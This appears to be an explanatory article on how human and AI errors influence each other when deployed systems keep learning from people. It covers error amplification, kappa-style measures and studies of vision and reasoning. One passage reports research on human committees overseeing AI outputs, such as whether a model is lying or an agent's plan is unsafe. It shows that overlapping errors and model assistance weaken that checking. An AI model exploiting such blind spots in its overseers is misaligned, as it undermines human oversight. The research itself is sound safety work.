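# How human and AI errors change each other when an AI system keeps learning from people

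## What an error profile is and how two of them could converge

An AI system that keeps learning from its users can pick up their mistakes, and users can pick up the system's mistakes if they work with it long enough. In the course of ordinary work, people respond to a model's outputs, and developers train the next version on those responses. Meanwhile, the people get used to the model and may begin to judge as it does. Shared mistakes matter most when a person is supposed to check the system's work, because a checker who makes the same mistakes will let them through.

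A hospital's model reads a patient's file and suggests pneumonia. The doctor accepts or changes the suggestion and records a diagnosis. A year later, the developers retrain the model on that year's records, including this one. If the patient never had pneumonia but the doctor accepted the suggestion, the new model learns the old model's mistake as though it were a doctor's finding. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call this error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They point out that once a model takes part in the decisions, nobody can separate human from machine error in the labels, the recorded answers later used as training targets.

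In Adam and colleagues' formal version, a condition is present or absent, and the record is correct except when the model raises a false alarm, which becomes the recorded answer with probability p. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition and the model raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 900, or 90 patients. If doctors let half of those alarms stand (p = 0.5), the record ends up with 145 positive cases, 45 of them wrong, and the next model trains on all of them. Adam and colleagues mostly set p to 1, which amounts to full automation, so how much real doctors lower p is a separate empirical question. They also set aside a similar-looking case, in which a correct alarm prompts treatment, the patient recovers, and the alarm then looks false in the record. That distorts the data too, but it needs different remedies.

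### The basic terms

Continual learning means repeatedly updating a model after release on data gathered during its use. A feedback loop is the wider cycle in which a model's output affects human decisions or outcomes, and the model is later trained on them. Observing one cycle can show that an error passes between people and the model, but it takes several cycles to see whether the error grows, fades or stabilizes.

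An error profile describes which items a person or AI system gets wrong, which wrong answers they give, and in which direction their errors lean. Two radiologists who each misread a tenth of their knee X-rays can have different profiles if one misses early arthritis and the other sees arthritis in healthy joints.

A person's error profile also depends on whether they have seen the model's answer. An unaided decision is made without seeing the model's output on that item, and an assisted decision is made after seeing it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists first made a diagnosis alone and then reviewed an AI agent's suggestion, so each case produced both an unaided and an assisted decision. Physicians occasionally abandoned a correct diagnosis for an incorrect suggestion. Psychologists use the term automation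 bias for the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output over one's own evidence or judgement. A hospital record normally holds only the assisted decision, so the next model trains on that one.

To call a decision a mistake, we need a ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of both the person and the model. Sometimes that answer becomes known only later. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) treats ground truth as an outcome that nobody knows when the decision is made, such as whether a borrower will repay. In medicine, the independent answer is often another expert's opinion, and the choice of expert can change whether a decision counts as a mistake.

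In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately fallible model. The model had been trained on labels from a public image repository. Measured against that repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help. A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same images independently and found 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy was 78.4% without the model and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main test.

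Dropping 23 images accounts for part of the shrinkage. But the model had seemed most useful on those images, where it steered students toward the repository's own labels. When Baltay and colleagues put the 23 back and counted them all as healthy, or all as diseased, the benefit was still not significant. The panel's grades are not definitive either, because its members agreed on the exact grade only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. It is therefore safe to conclude only that the benefit depended on which experts did the grading.

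### Measuring shared errors

Accuracy counts mistakes and ignores where they fall. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for the missing part, error consistency: how far two parties succeed and fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They took over Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

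Agreement here means both parties are right on an item or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree by chance if their errors were independent, which is the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates.

Suppose a doctor and a model judge the same 100 items. Both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 12. The doctor alone is wrong on 8, and the model alone is wrong on another 8, so each is 80% accurate. Observed agreement is 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

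If the two had erred independently, they would have shared about 4 errors instead of 12, and kappa would be 0. If they had shared all 20, kappa would be 1. Kappa falls below 0 when the two share fewer errors than chance predicts. This is called complementarity, and it lets each correct the other. At 80% accuracy, the lowest possible kappa is −0.25, which occurs when they share no errors. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a test of answering questions about images, the best models reach a kappa of about 0.4 with people, while people reach up to 0.63 with one another.

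Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) give kappa a more intuitive reading in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of responses that one party would have to copy from the other to produce the observed overlap. In the example, suppose the model copies the doctor's result on 50 typical items and answers the other 50 independently. The copied half yields 40 shared successes and 10 shared failures. The independent half yields 32 shared successes, 2 shared failures and 8 solo errors for each party. The totals match the numbers above. Two parties can also reach a kappa of 0.5 without any contact if the same items are hard for both.

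Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ or change, as they usually do in a system that keeps learning. Suppose the model improves to 95%, and its five remaining errors all fall on items that the doctor also gets wrong. Kappa drops from 0.5 to about 0.35, the highest value those two accuracies allow. Taken alone, the drop looks like divergence, even though the model no longer makes any errors the doctor doesn't share. If exactly one party is perfect, kappa is 0 regardless of the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items, so a small rise between two versions of a model may mean very little.

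Error consistency also doesn't measure which wrong answers the two parties gave. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) imagine two systems with almost the same accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats and the other bears for books. Their solution, misclassification agreement, measures how often both parties give the same wrong answer on the items they both get wrong, again using the kappa formula to correct for chance. Suppose that, for the 12 shared errors in the example, there are four possible diagnoses, each party uses all four equally often, and the two name the same wrong diagnosis on 9. Observed agreement is 0.75, expected agreement is 0.25, and misclassification agreement is 0.5 / 0.75, about 0.67. Similarly, two students who keep choosing the same wrong options on an exam probably share a misunderstanding, or else the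 questions misled them both. The measure adds no information on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same.

Unlike those two measures, class-level error divergence doesn't require the two parties to judge the same items. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compute it in three steps in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*. For each true class (each actual disease, say), they tabulate how each party's wrong answers are distributed over the other classes. They then compare the two parties' distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Finally, they average over the classes, giving more weight to those with more errors. The measure can therefore compare this year's doctors with last year's, who saw different patients. But two parties can have identical distributions without ever failing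 on the same patient.

People can fail on the same items without giving the same wrong answers. Xu and colleagues found that, on images with strongly reduced contrast, people failed on largely the same pictures but named different wrong objects.

### Four developments under one name

Strictly speaking, two error profiles converge when they become more similar over time. But people can easily use the word "convergence" for four different developments, each of which needs its own evidence.

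The model's errors may become more like human errors. To test this, a researcher would give successive versions of the model the same set of items with known answers, and compare each version's answers with unaided human answers collected before anyone had used the model. If the model's errors are becoming more human, error consistency or misclassification agreement should rise from version to version. The human answers have to stay fixed because otherwise the rise could come from a change in human errors.

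Unaided human judgement may move toward the model's errors. Measuring this requires keeping the model fixed. People take the test without seeing the model's output, work with the model for some weeks or months, and then take an equivalent test, again without its output. A comparison group that never used the model would help a good deal, because judgement also drifts for other reasons.

People's assisted answers may agree with the model even when their own judgment hasn't changed. A doctor can follow a tool all day and judge exactly as before once it is switched off. Detecting this takes two answers from the same person on the same item, one from before they see the model's output and one from after. Baltay and colleagues recorded both and found that, by the repository's labels, seeing the output turned 184 wrong answers into right ones and 59 right answers into wrong ones. The students'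 answers before seeing the output were 60.4% accurate, the same as in the session without the model. This gives no sign that their own judgment had changed, although equal accuracy can't rule it out.

Ordinary clinical records don't include the clinician's answer from before they saw the AI's suggestion. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging every AI-influenced entry with the model version, the confidence score and whether the clinician modified the suggestion. Developers could then track how much of their training data a model had already influenced. But when a clinician left a suggestion unmodified, the tags wouldn't show whether they had reached the same diagnosis alone or deferred to the model.

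Finally, both parties may agree more because each makes fewer errors. If two independent parties improve from 80% to 95% accuracy, their raw agreement rises from 0.68 to 0.905, while kappa stays at 0. Detecting this kind of convergence requires measuring each party's own accuracy over time against an independent standard. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) gives tentative evidence of such improvement in humans. Clinicians who worked with an alert tool called AI Consult seemed to learn to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. If so, their own judgement became more accurate.

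Equal accuracy does not show that a model has taken on human errors or that people have taken on the model's. A doctor and a model that each get 80 of 100 cases right may share all 20 of their errors or none. Nor does equal accuracy show that assisted answers follow the model, because a doctor who overrules equal numbers of good and bad suggestions will also end up with the model's score. Higher accuracy does not show that a model's errors resemble people's either. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on recognising silhouettes. Of the 34 that were more accurate than the human observers, only four made errors as consistent with people's as people's errors were with one another's.

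### Random error and systematic bias

Whether a mistake persists as people and an AI system learn from each other depends a good deal on whether it is random or systematic. If nine doctors each get a fifth of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 2% of the questions. If all nine miss the same fifth, the majority is wrong on 20%, and adding more doctors who make the same errors doesn't help. Similarly, when a model learns from many people's answers, random errors tend to cancel out as the data grow, but the model learns shared errors as if they were correct.

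The difficulty of the items affects whether shared or individual errors dominate. Xu and colleagues found that mildly distorted images often contained "false leads", features that drew several observers to the same wrong answer. With stronger distortion, errors depended more on the individual observer and were less systematic. Moderately hard cases, where people tend to make the same mistake, may therefore be the most likely to teach a model a common human error, although this is an inference from single tests, not from retraining.

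Errors that a model adds to its own training data are almost inevitably systematic, because they cluster on the kinds of case the model already misjudges. Adam and colleagues found that a range of techniques designed for learning from noisy labels could not handle such errors.

### Kinds of feedback loop

The hospital example is one of several feedback loops. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted these loops by which part of the process a decision alters and checked the scheme against 27 papers.

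| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward to be judged next | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and its training data lose their voices |
| Individual | The person's actual traits or opinions | A news recommender shifts a reader's political views |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
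| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans |
| Outcome | The result that someone later records | A high-risk rating brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

The pneumonia case fits best under outcome loops, because the suggestion changes the diagnosis that later counts as the correct answer. Several loops can run at once, and a single lending decision can start all five. Some loops also have what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial form, in which people adapt to get a better decision, as when an applicant trains for an admissions test without becoming better prepared for college.

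A feedback loop can reduce errors as well as create them. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that estimates users' interest in an item on a scale from 0 to 1. In the feature-loop version, the starting estimates were noisy for everyone and, for one group, also 0.2 too low on average. Each round brought in accurate new information about the users, and after 50,000 steps both the noise and the bias had nearly disappeared. In the outcome-loop version, the recommendation itself made a click 20% more or less likely. The model started out unbiased but ended up about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. It stayed at what control theorists would call a stable point, where further rounds of deployment and retraining no longer change performance. The two runs differed in their new data, which reflected what users actually liked in the first run but had already been influenced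 by the model in the second.

All five loops concern the people being judged or the data about them. The scheme has no separate category for changes in the judge, such as a doctor whose unaided X-ray readings drift toward the model's. The individual loop comes closest, in systems where the person whose opinions shift also trains the model through their reactions.

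## How alike human and AI errors are before the two learn from each other

A doctor and a diagnostic model can share errors when a hospital first installs the model, because some X-rays are unclear enough to mislead anyone and the developers may have trained the model on earlier doctors' diagnoses. To find out whether working together makes their errors more alike, researchers first need to know how alike the errors were at the start. They can measure this by giving people and a fully trained model the same items separately, so that neither learns from the other during the test.

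### Distorted photographs

Much of this work uses photographs that researchers have blurred, faded or covered in noise, because clean ones produce too few errors to compare. Xu and colleagues took their human answers from a public benchmark, *modelvshuman*, for which people in a laboratory had sorted distorted images into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. They used 14 of its 17 image sets, covering 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four people's answers for each. They compared those answers with those of 31 models.

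A blur setting and a contrast setting have no common unit, so Xu and colleagues scaled every distortion by how much it hurt human accuracy. They first converted each accuracy *a* to a logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100%. They then calculated:

score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

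On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that lowered accuracy to 70% (a logit of 0.85) would score (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. Two distortions with that score are equally hard for people, even if one is blur and the other is noise.

The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues treat as separate regimes of difficulty. They ranked three families of model in the middle two groups: convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of an image; vision transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of an image; and vision-language models, which learn from images and their captions.

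| Regime | Human performance | Which models err most like people |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as good as on clean images | No ranking, because errors are rare |
| Near | Moderately worse, with people failing on many of the same images | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| Far | Much worse, with errors depending more on the individual | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
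| Extreme | No better than guessing | No ranking, because the images hold too little information |

Under mild distortions (the near regime), vision transformers' errors were the least consistent with people's, even though these models were typically more accurate than convolutional networks on clean images. Under strong blur and noise (the far regime), the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. A researcher would therefore judge convolutional networks more human-like than vision transformers after testing only mild distortions, but less human-like after testing only strong ones. Similarly, if a hospital's cases became harder over a year, the measured similarity between its doctors and an AI model could change even if neither had learned from the other.

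The models differed in training as well as architecture, so the rankings don't show that architecture determines how closely a model's errors resemble people's. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers had learned from a standard set of labelled photographs, while the vision-language models had learned from captioned images, often far more of them. Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the difference in rankings comes from training.

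### People as the yardstick

Two people don't make identical errors, so a kappa of 1 would be an unreasonable standard for a model. If pairs of people reach 0.5 on some set of images, a model that reaches 0.45 with them is nearly as similar to a person as another person is. If people's errors have nothing in common, there is no human pattern for the model to match. Xu and colleagues therefore treated human–human agreement as the ceiling and divided each model's similarity to people by people's similarity to one another under the same distortion.

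No model approached that ceiling overall, though several came close on misclassification agreement under mild distortions. But a model and a person were less likely than two people to fail on the same images.

Some of the gap arises mathematically, because unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can go, and a person and a model often differ in accuracy more than two people do. Klein and colleagues suggest choosing test items that people get right about half the time, so that kappa can still be read as a share of copied responses however accurate the model is. This would be especially useful for a system that keeps learning, since its accuracy is likely to change between tests.

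Geirhos and colleagues first applied their measure of error consistency to convolutional networks in 2020. In 2021, Geirhos and other colleagues published the benchmark that Xu and colleagues later used. Across its 52 models, error consistency was roughly 0.2 lower between humans and models than between humans. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data with confidence intervals, this difference remained, but many of the differences between models did not. Newer models trained on huge web collections had not closed the gap by 2025. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark built for such models, their error consistency with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

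The silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi is the clearest sign of change, because four proprietary models reached the human level on it. The average pair among the ten human observers had a kappa of 0.489, and the strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.59 against the whole panel. Those scores were still within the human range, since individual pairs of people scored from 0.15 to 0.81 and the most typical observer scored 0.616 against the other nine.

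The test had only 80 images, and the confidence interval for the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, included the average for human pairs. Models that beat people on accuracy but missed the ceiling typically reached about 78% of it. Similarity on one task also did not carry over well to others. Across the four visual tasks Athreya and Malladi used, the correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. A model that makes errors like people's on outlines may not do so on other tasks, so each use of a system needs its own baseline measurement.

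### Errors in overseeing AI

For someone checking an AI system, catching the model's errors matters more than whether those errors look human. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 3,957 questions like those human overseers face, such as whether a model is lying, whether an agent's plan is unsafe, or whether a factual answer is right. At least three people answered each question without help from the model, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 65.3%.

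Their results combined as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

These figures give a kappa of about 0.39. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would therefore have been right 78.0% of the time instead of 87%, so the overlap that existed before any loop lowered the best achievable accuracy by about nine points. If kappa rose to 0.6 while both accuracies stayed the same, the best achievable accuracy would fall to about 73%.

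Pairing Sonnet with a second AI model would have worked less well than pairing it with the human committee. On the questions that Shi and colleagues held out for testing, the correlation between human and model errors was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Always picking the right source would have given an accuracy of 78.1% to 79.1% for a committee paired with one of the models, but only 74.9% for the two models together. The committees added more even though they were slightly less accurate than either model.

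Nobody always knows which source to trust, and Shi and colleagues found no good substitute for that knowledge. They tested rules such as "take the more confident answer" on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 points below those from the better of the two sources alone.

The figures come only from datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Shi and colleagues selected these because a model that is nearly always right leaves people little to correct. Ordinary work may contain fewer errors of every kind. It is also unclear how much the raters relied on outside help. Only one dataset's instructions are known to have prohibited it, and nobody recorded whether raters looked things up online. If some of them asked a chatbot, the true overlap between people and models would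 be smaller than measured.

Other raters answered the same questions with a model's help. In one version, Sonnet offered three candidate answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, committee accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions the models got right, committee accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

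Human and model errors thus overlapped more during the session in which raters received help, before anyone had retrained a model. Because the raters had help with these decisions, the greater overlap doesn't show that their own judgement had changed. Different people took part in each version, and it isn't clear from the records whether Shi and colleagues assigned them at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the increase.

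### Reasoning about soup and coloured grids

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models 433 everyday puzzles like this one: a pot of soup is on a table, and someone turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? Many people answer "warmer", although the soup isn't on the stove. People averaged 71% correct, and their success depended heavily on details that shouldn't matter. In a follow-up set, 79% answered correctly when the item on the table was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

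The language models had trouble with many of the same puzzles as people. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the puzzles into 22 groups by topic and format. Across these groups, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, favoured the right answer. In 15 of the groups, the model's answers resembled individual people's about as closely as people's answers resembled one another's. In a second set of participants, people who had missed a puzzle were much more likely to miss it again when it came back later, so the human errors weren't just lapses of attention.

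The more capable models made errors that were less like people's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and both matched the human pattern less well because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Gemma 4 12B matched it best but scored only 61%. For this kind of question, a person would therefore be better at catching a strong model's errors than a weak one's, though the strong model would make fewer.

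Results on abstract puzzles are more mixed. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers from more than 1,000 people and from two language models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. For each wrong answer, they had another language model make small edits to a program that solved the puzzle correctly, and kept the edited programs that reproduced the wrong answer exactly.

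In one puzzle, the correct rule colours the least common shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Both people and models often made mistakes like this, choosing rules that were simpler than the correct one, fit only some of the examples, or relied on the wrong feature of the shapes.

People and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. They also made different kinds of mistakes. People more often skipped a drawing or recolouring step, while models more often added an arithmetic operation that didn't belong.

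The similarity in kind may be somewhat overstated. The search could find only programs a few edits away from the correct one, and it reproduced about half of the humans' wrong answers and about half of the models'. The rest may have less in common. When people check a model's answers, the low correlation between success rates matters more than the similarity in kind. A person who oversimplifies the way a model does can still correct it if the two oversimplify on different puzzles, but in the stove example they fail on the same one.

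### Errors inherited from human text

None of these language models had learned from the people in the tests. Their shared errors may instead come from the human writing that developers use to train language models. Large collections of text contain many factual errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, may reproduce them. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a base model into a useful assistant, removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

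If models resemble people because they learn from human text, base models should resemble people more than the assistants that developers build from them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how much probability a model gave to each person's responses. In nearly every direct comparison, the base model predicted these responses better than its post-trained version.

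The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues also considered another explanation, that post-trained models give more predictable answers and so miss the variety in human behaviour. If that were the whole explanation, the models' single most likely answer should have matched people's at least as often as before post-training, but it matched them less often.

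The result fits the idea that models learn human-like errors from text and that post-training then removes some of them. The evidence is indirect because Binz and colleagues scored all responses, including correct ones and matters of taste. Shared text must also make people and models similar through something subtler than common phrases, because Studdiford and Lupyan found that the similarity remained after they accounted for how often the puzzles' word sequences occur and how improbable they were according to a small, older language model.

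Human text can't explain the image results in the same way, because the convolutional networks that Xu and colleagues tested had learned from labelled photographs. They still shared errors with people when the images were mildly distorted. A more likely reason is that blur hides the same details from both people and networks. An overlap in errors found in a hospital could therefore come from hard cases, human-made training data or months of mutual influence, and a single measurement can't separate these causes.

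Developers can also make a model more human-like on purpose. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model further trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. It predicted people better than its base model did, even in experiments left out of its training, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Further training on human responses can thus make a model behave more like people on new tasks, as it would have to for the model to converge with them. But Centaur's training rewarded imitation, whereas post-training for an assistant usually rewards answers that are correct or that users like. What a continually updated system picks up from people will therefore depend on which of these its developers reward.

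### Why newer models are not evidence of a loop

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared descriptions of 200 images by nine models released between 2017 and 2025. Half the images were film scenes with complicated social behaviour. For a scene of a laughing nurse giving a boy an injection, the 2017 model mentioned a boy in a baseball hat and a man, while a 2024 model described a medical professional injecting a young patient. On the film scenes, the four older models' descriptions were worse than the lowest-ranked human ones, and the newer models' descriptions came close to the best human ones.

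Murlidaran and Eckstein tracked five kinds of error. Four almost disappeared: overlooking objects, misnaming them, inventing them, and recognizing them but leaving them out. The fifth, relying on different parts of the image than people do, became less common but persisted.

The models' descriptions became more like human ones. But two accurate descriptions of the same scene will resemble each other whoever writes them, so most of this change may come from the models becoming more accurate. Developers also changed the architecture, size, training data and training methods between 2017 and 2025, and any of these could have produced the change without any reactions from users. The comparison also could not show whether people had changed, because all nine models were compared with the same human descriptions.

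Whether newer AI models seem to be growing more like people depends on whether one looks at the base models or at the effect of later training. Binz and colleagues found that newer base models in Alibaba's Qwen family predicted human behaviour better than older ones. But training the models to follow instructions made their predictions worse, and this loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

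To show that the exchange with users made a model's errors more like people's, a researcher would need two copies of the same model. One copy would learn from cases that people had judged after seeing its output, and the other from the same number of similar cases judged by people who had never seen it. The researcher would then give both copies the same test and compare their errors with answers collected beforehand from people working without AI. If both copies became more like people by the same amount, learning from human labels would be enough to explain the change. Only a difference between the copies would suggest that the exchange itself had an effect.

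## The emotion-judgement experiment: a small human bias learned, enlarged and passed back

Researchers in a laboratory can decide who learns from whom, which is rarely possible in a hospital. Glickman and Sharot (2024) did this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* by splitting the exchange between people and a model into three stages. One group of people judged faces, a neural network learned from their judgements, and a second group then worked with the network. The whole study had 1,401 participants, most of whom took part in control conditions and further experiments.

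### A slight lean towards "sad"

The first 50 participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces. Each set appeared for half a second, and the participant said whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. The faces came from a series of 50 that ran in small steps from very sad to very happy, so every set had a known average. Glickman and Sharot paired each set with another that was exactly as happy as the first was sad, so half of the sets were more sad. They measured bias as the share of "more sad" answers minus one half.

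People answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, about 3 percentage points above an even split. Much of this bias came from the first quarter of the trials, when the share was 56.7%. Over the rest it averaged 51.9%. People seemed to be correcting themselves with practice, but their early answers stayed in the network's training data.

The network was convolutional, like some of the models in the distorted-photograph tests. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on the true answers, it classified 96% of 300 new sets correctly and had almost no lean. When they trained it on the 5,000 human answers, it classified 65% of the new sets as "more sad", so the lean had grown from 3 points to 15. Networks with other architectures gave similar results.

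The network was also slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from, at 66% compared with 63%. Given each party's accuracy and lean, people misjudged about 34% of the sad sets and 40% of the happy ones, while the network misjudged about 19% and 49%, respectively. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a small improvement and missed that the errors had become much more one-sided.

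### Why the network's lean grew

Glickman and Sharot suspected the bias grew because the human answers were noisy. To test this, they trained the network on four sets of labels, three of which had the same 3-point bias but differed in accuracy.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Lean in the labels | Accuracy of the network | Lean of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
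| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

With nearly accurate labels, the network reproduced the lean without enlarging it. With random labels, it classified every single set as "more sad".

A classifier like this one estimates the probability of each answer and gives the more likely one. If the labels are random, the faces don't help to predict them, so the best estimate for every set is a 53% chance of "more sad", and the classifier gives that answer every time. Training also favours this constant answer because it matches 53% of the labels. Answering "more sad" on a random 53% of the sets would match only 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50.2%.

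In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) proved that this can happen even when a model's probabilities are right on average. The bias arises in the last step, when the model turns a probability into a single answer. If the available information is useless, every item gets the most common label. If the model can identify every item with certainty, the step adds no bias. Between these extremes, the model's average error limits how much bias the step can add.

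The human answers fall between the extremes. A simplified example shows how a 3-point lean can become a 15-point one. Suppose that, out of 100 sets, the network recognises 35 as sad and 35 as happy, and people labelled all of those correctly. The network cannot tell the other 30 apart, and people called 18 of them sad and 12 happy. The labels then contain 53 "more sad" answers. For the 30 unclear sets, "more sad" is always the more likely label, so the network gives that answer for all 30, which brings its total to 65.

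Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a formula for a case in which the best possible classifier is known exactly. The items belong to two classes, and their measurements follow bell curves of the same width. Let *p* be the share of the commoner class and *D* the distance between the centres of the two classes, in standard deviations. The classifier then predicts the commoner class with this frequency:

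share predicted = 1 − (1 − *p*) Φ(β + *D*/2) − *p* Φ(β − *D*/2), where β = −ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *D*

Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For a 53/47 split in the labels, the formula gives 54% when the classes are two standard deviations apart, 60% when they are half a standard deviation apart, 66% at 0.3 and 89% at 0.1. The percentage rises only because the classes become harder to tell apart.

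The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Dong and colleagues studied a commercial file that assigns American voters to their most likely ethnic group according to a model. In North Carolina, where voters can state their own ethnicity, the file listed 28.2% fewer African-American voters than had identified themselves that way. Errors in the model's probabilities caused 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and always choosing the most likely group caused the other 11.9. Dong and colleagues removed the second part by assigning labels to the whole file at once, so that the totals matched the model's probabilities. This lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%.

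A real network can also add a bias of its own. Leino and colleagues found that the usual training method gives too much weight to weak clues when data are scarce. If more of the weak clues point to one class, the model overpredicts that class, even if the labels are evenly split. The effect shrank as they added training data. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues found that amplification varied with a model's accuracy, capacity, overconfidence and amount of training data. The fivefold growth in the emotion experiment is therefore specific to its task, its networks and its 5,000 very noisy answers, and the same human bias could grow much less or much more in other settings.

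### What the next group of people learned

In the third stage, 50 new participants first judged 150 sets of faces alone. They too leaned slightly towards "more sad" at first but lost this bias with practice. Over all 150 sets, they gave that answer 49.9% of the time. They then judged another 300 sets with the network. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and decided whether to change theirs.

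When the network disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 32.7% of the time. In a separate experiment without any partner, people changed only 4.0% of their answers, so most of the switching was a response to the network. But participants made all these switches after seeing the network's answer, so the 32.7% figure doesn't show whether their unassisted judgement changed.

Their first answers are better evidence of a change in judgement, because participants gave them before seeing the network's output for that set. Within a single session, the share of these answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first 50 trials with the network to 61.4% in the last 50, close to the network's 65%.

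Glickman and Sharot describe this as an increase in people's initial bias. However, practice had already removed that bias by the time these participants started interacting with the network. The network brought it back in a stronger form, having learned it partly from other people's first few minutes at the task. Similarly, a hospital that trains a model on its records may preserve mistakes that its doctors have since stopped making.

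To test whether people would pass on the bias in the same way, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human participants. Fifty people saw 100 sets of faces, each with an answer from someone in the first group, and then judged ten new sets on their own. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's 53.1%. Another 50 participants then worked with the second group's answers. They answered "more sad" 50.6% of the time beforehand and 51.5% during the exchange, and this share didn't rise over time.

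People may have enlarged the bias less because they had more to draw on than the 100 examples. Glickman and Sharot also note that the people in the middle group probably already had about the same bias as the answers they learned from, so there was little reason for it to grow.

### The effect of the label "AI"

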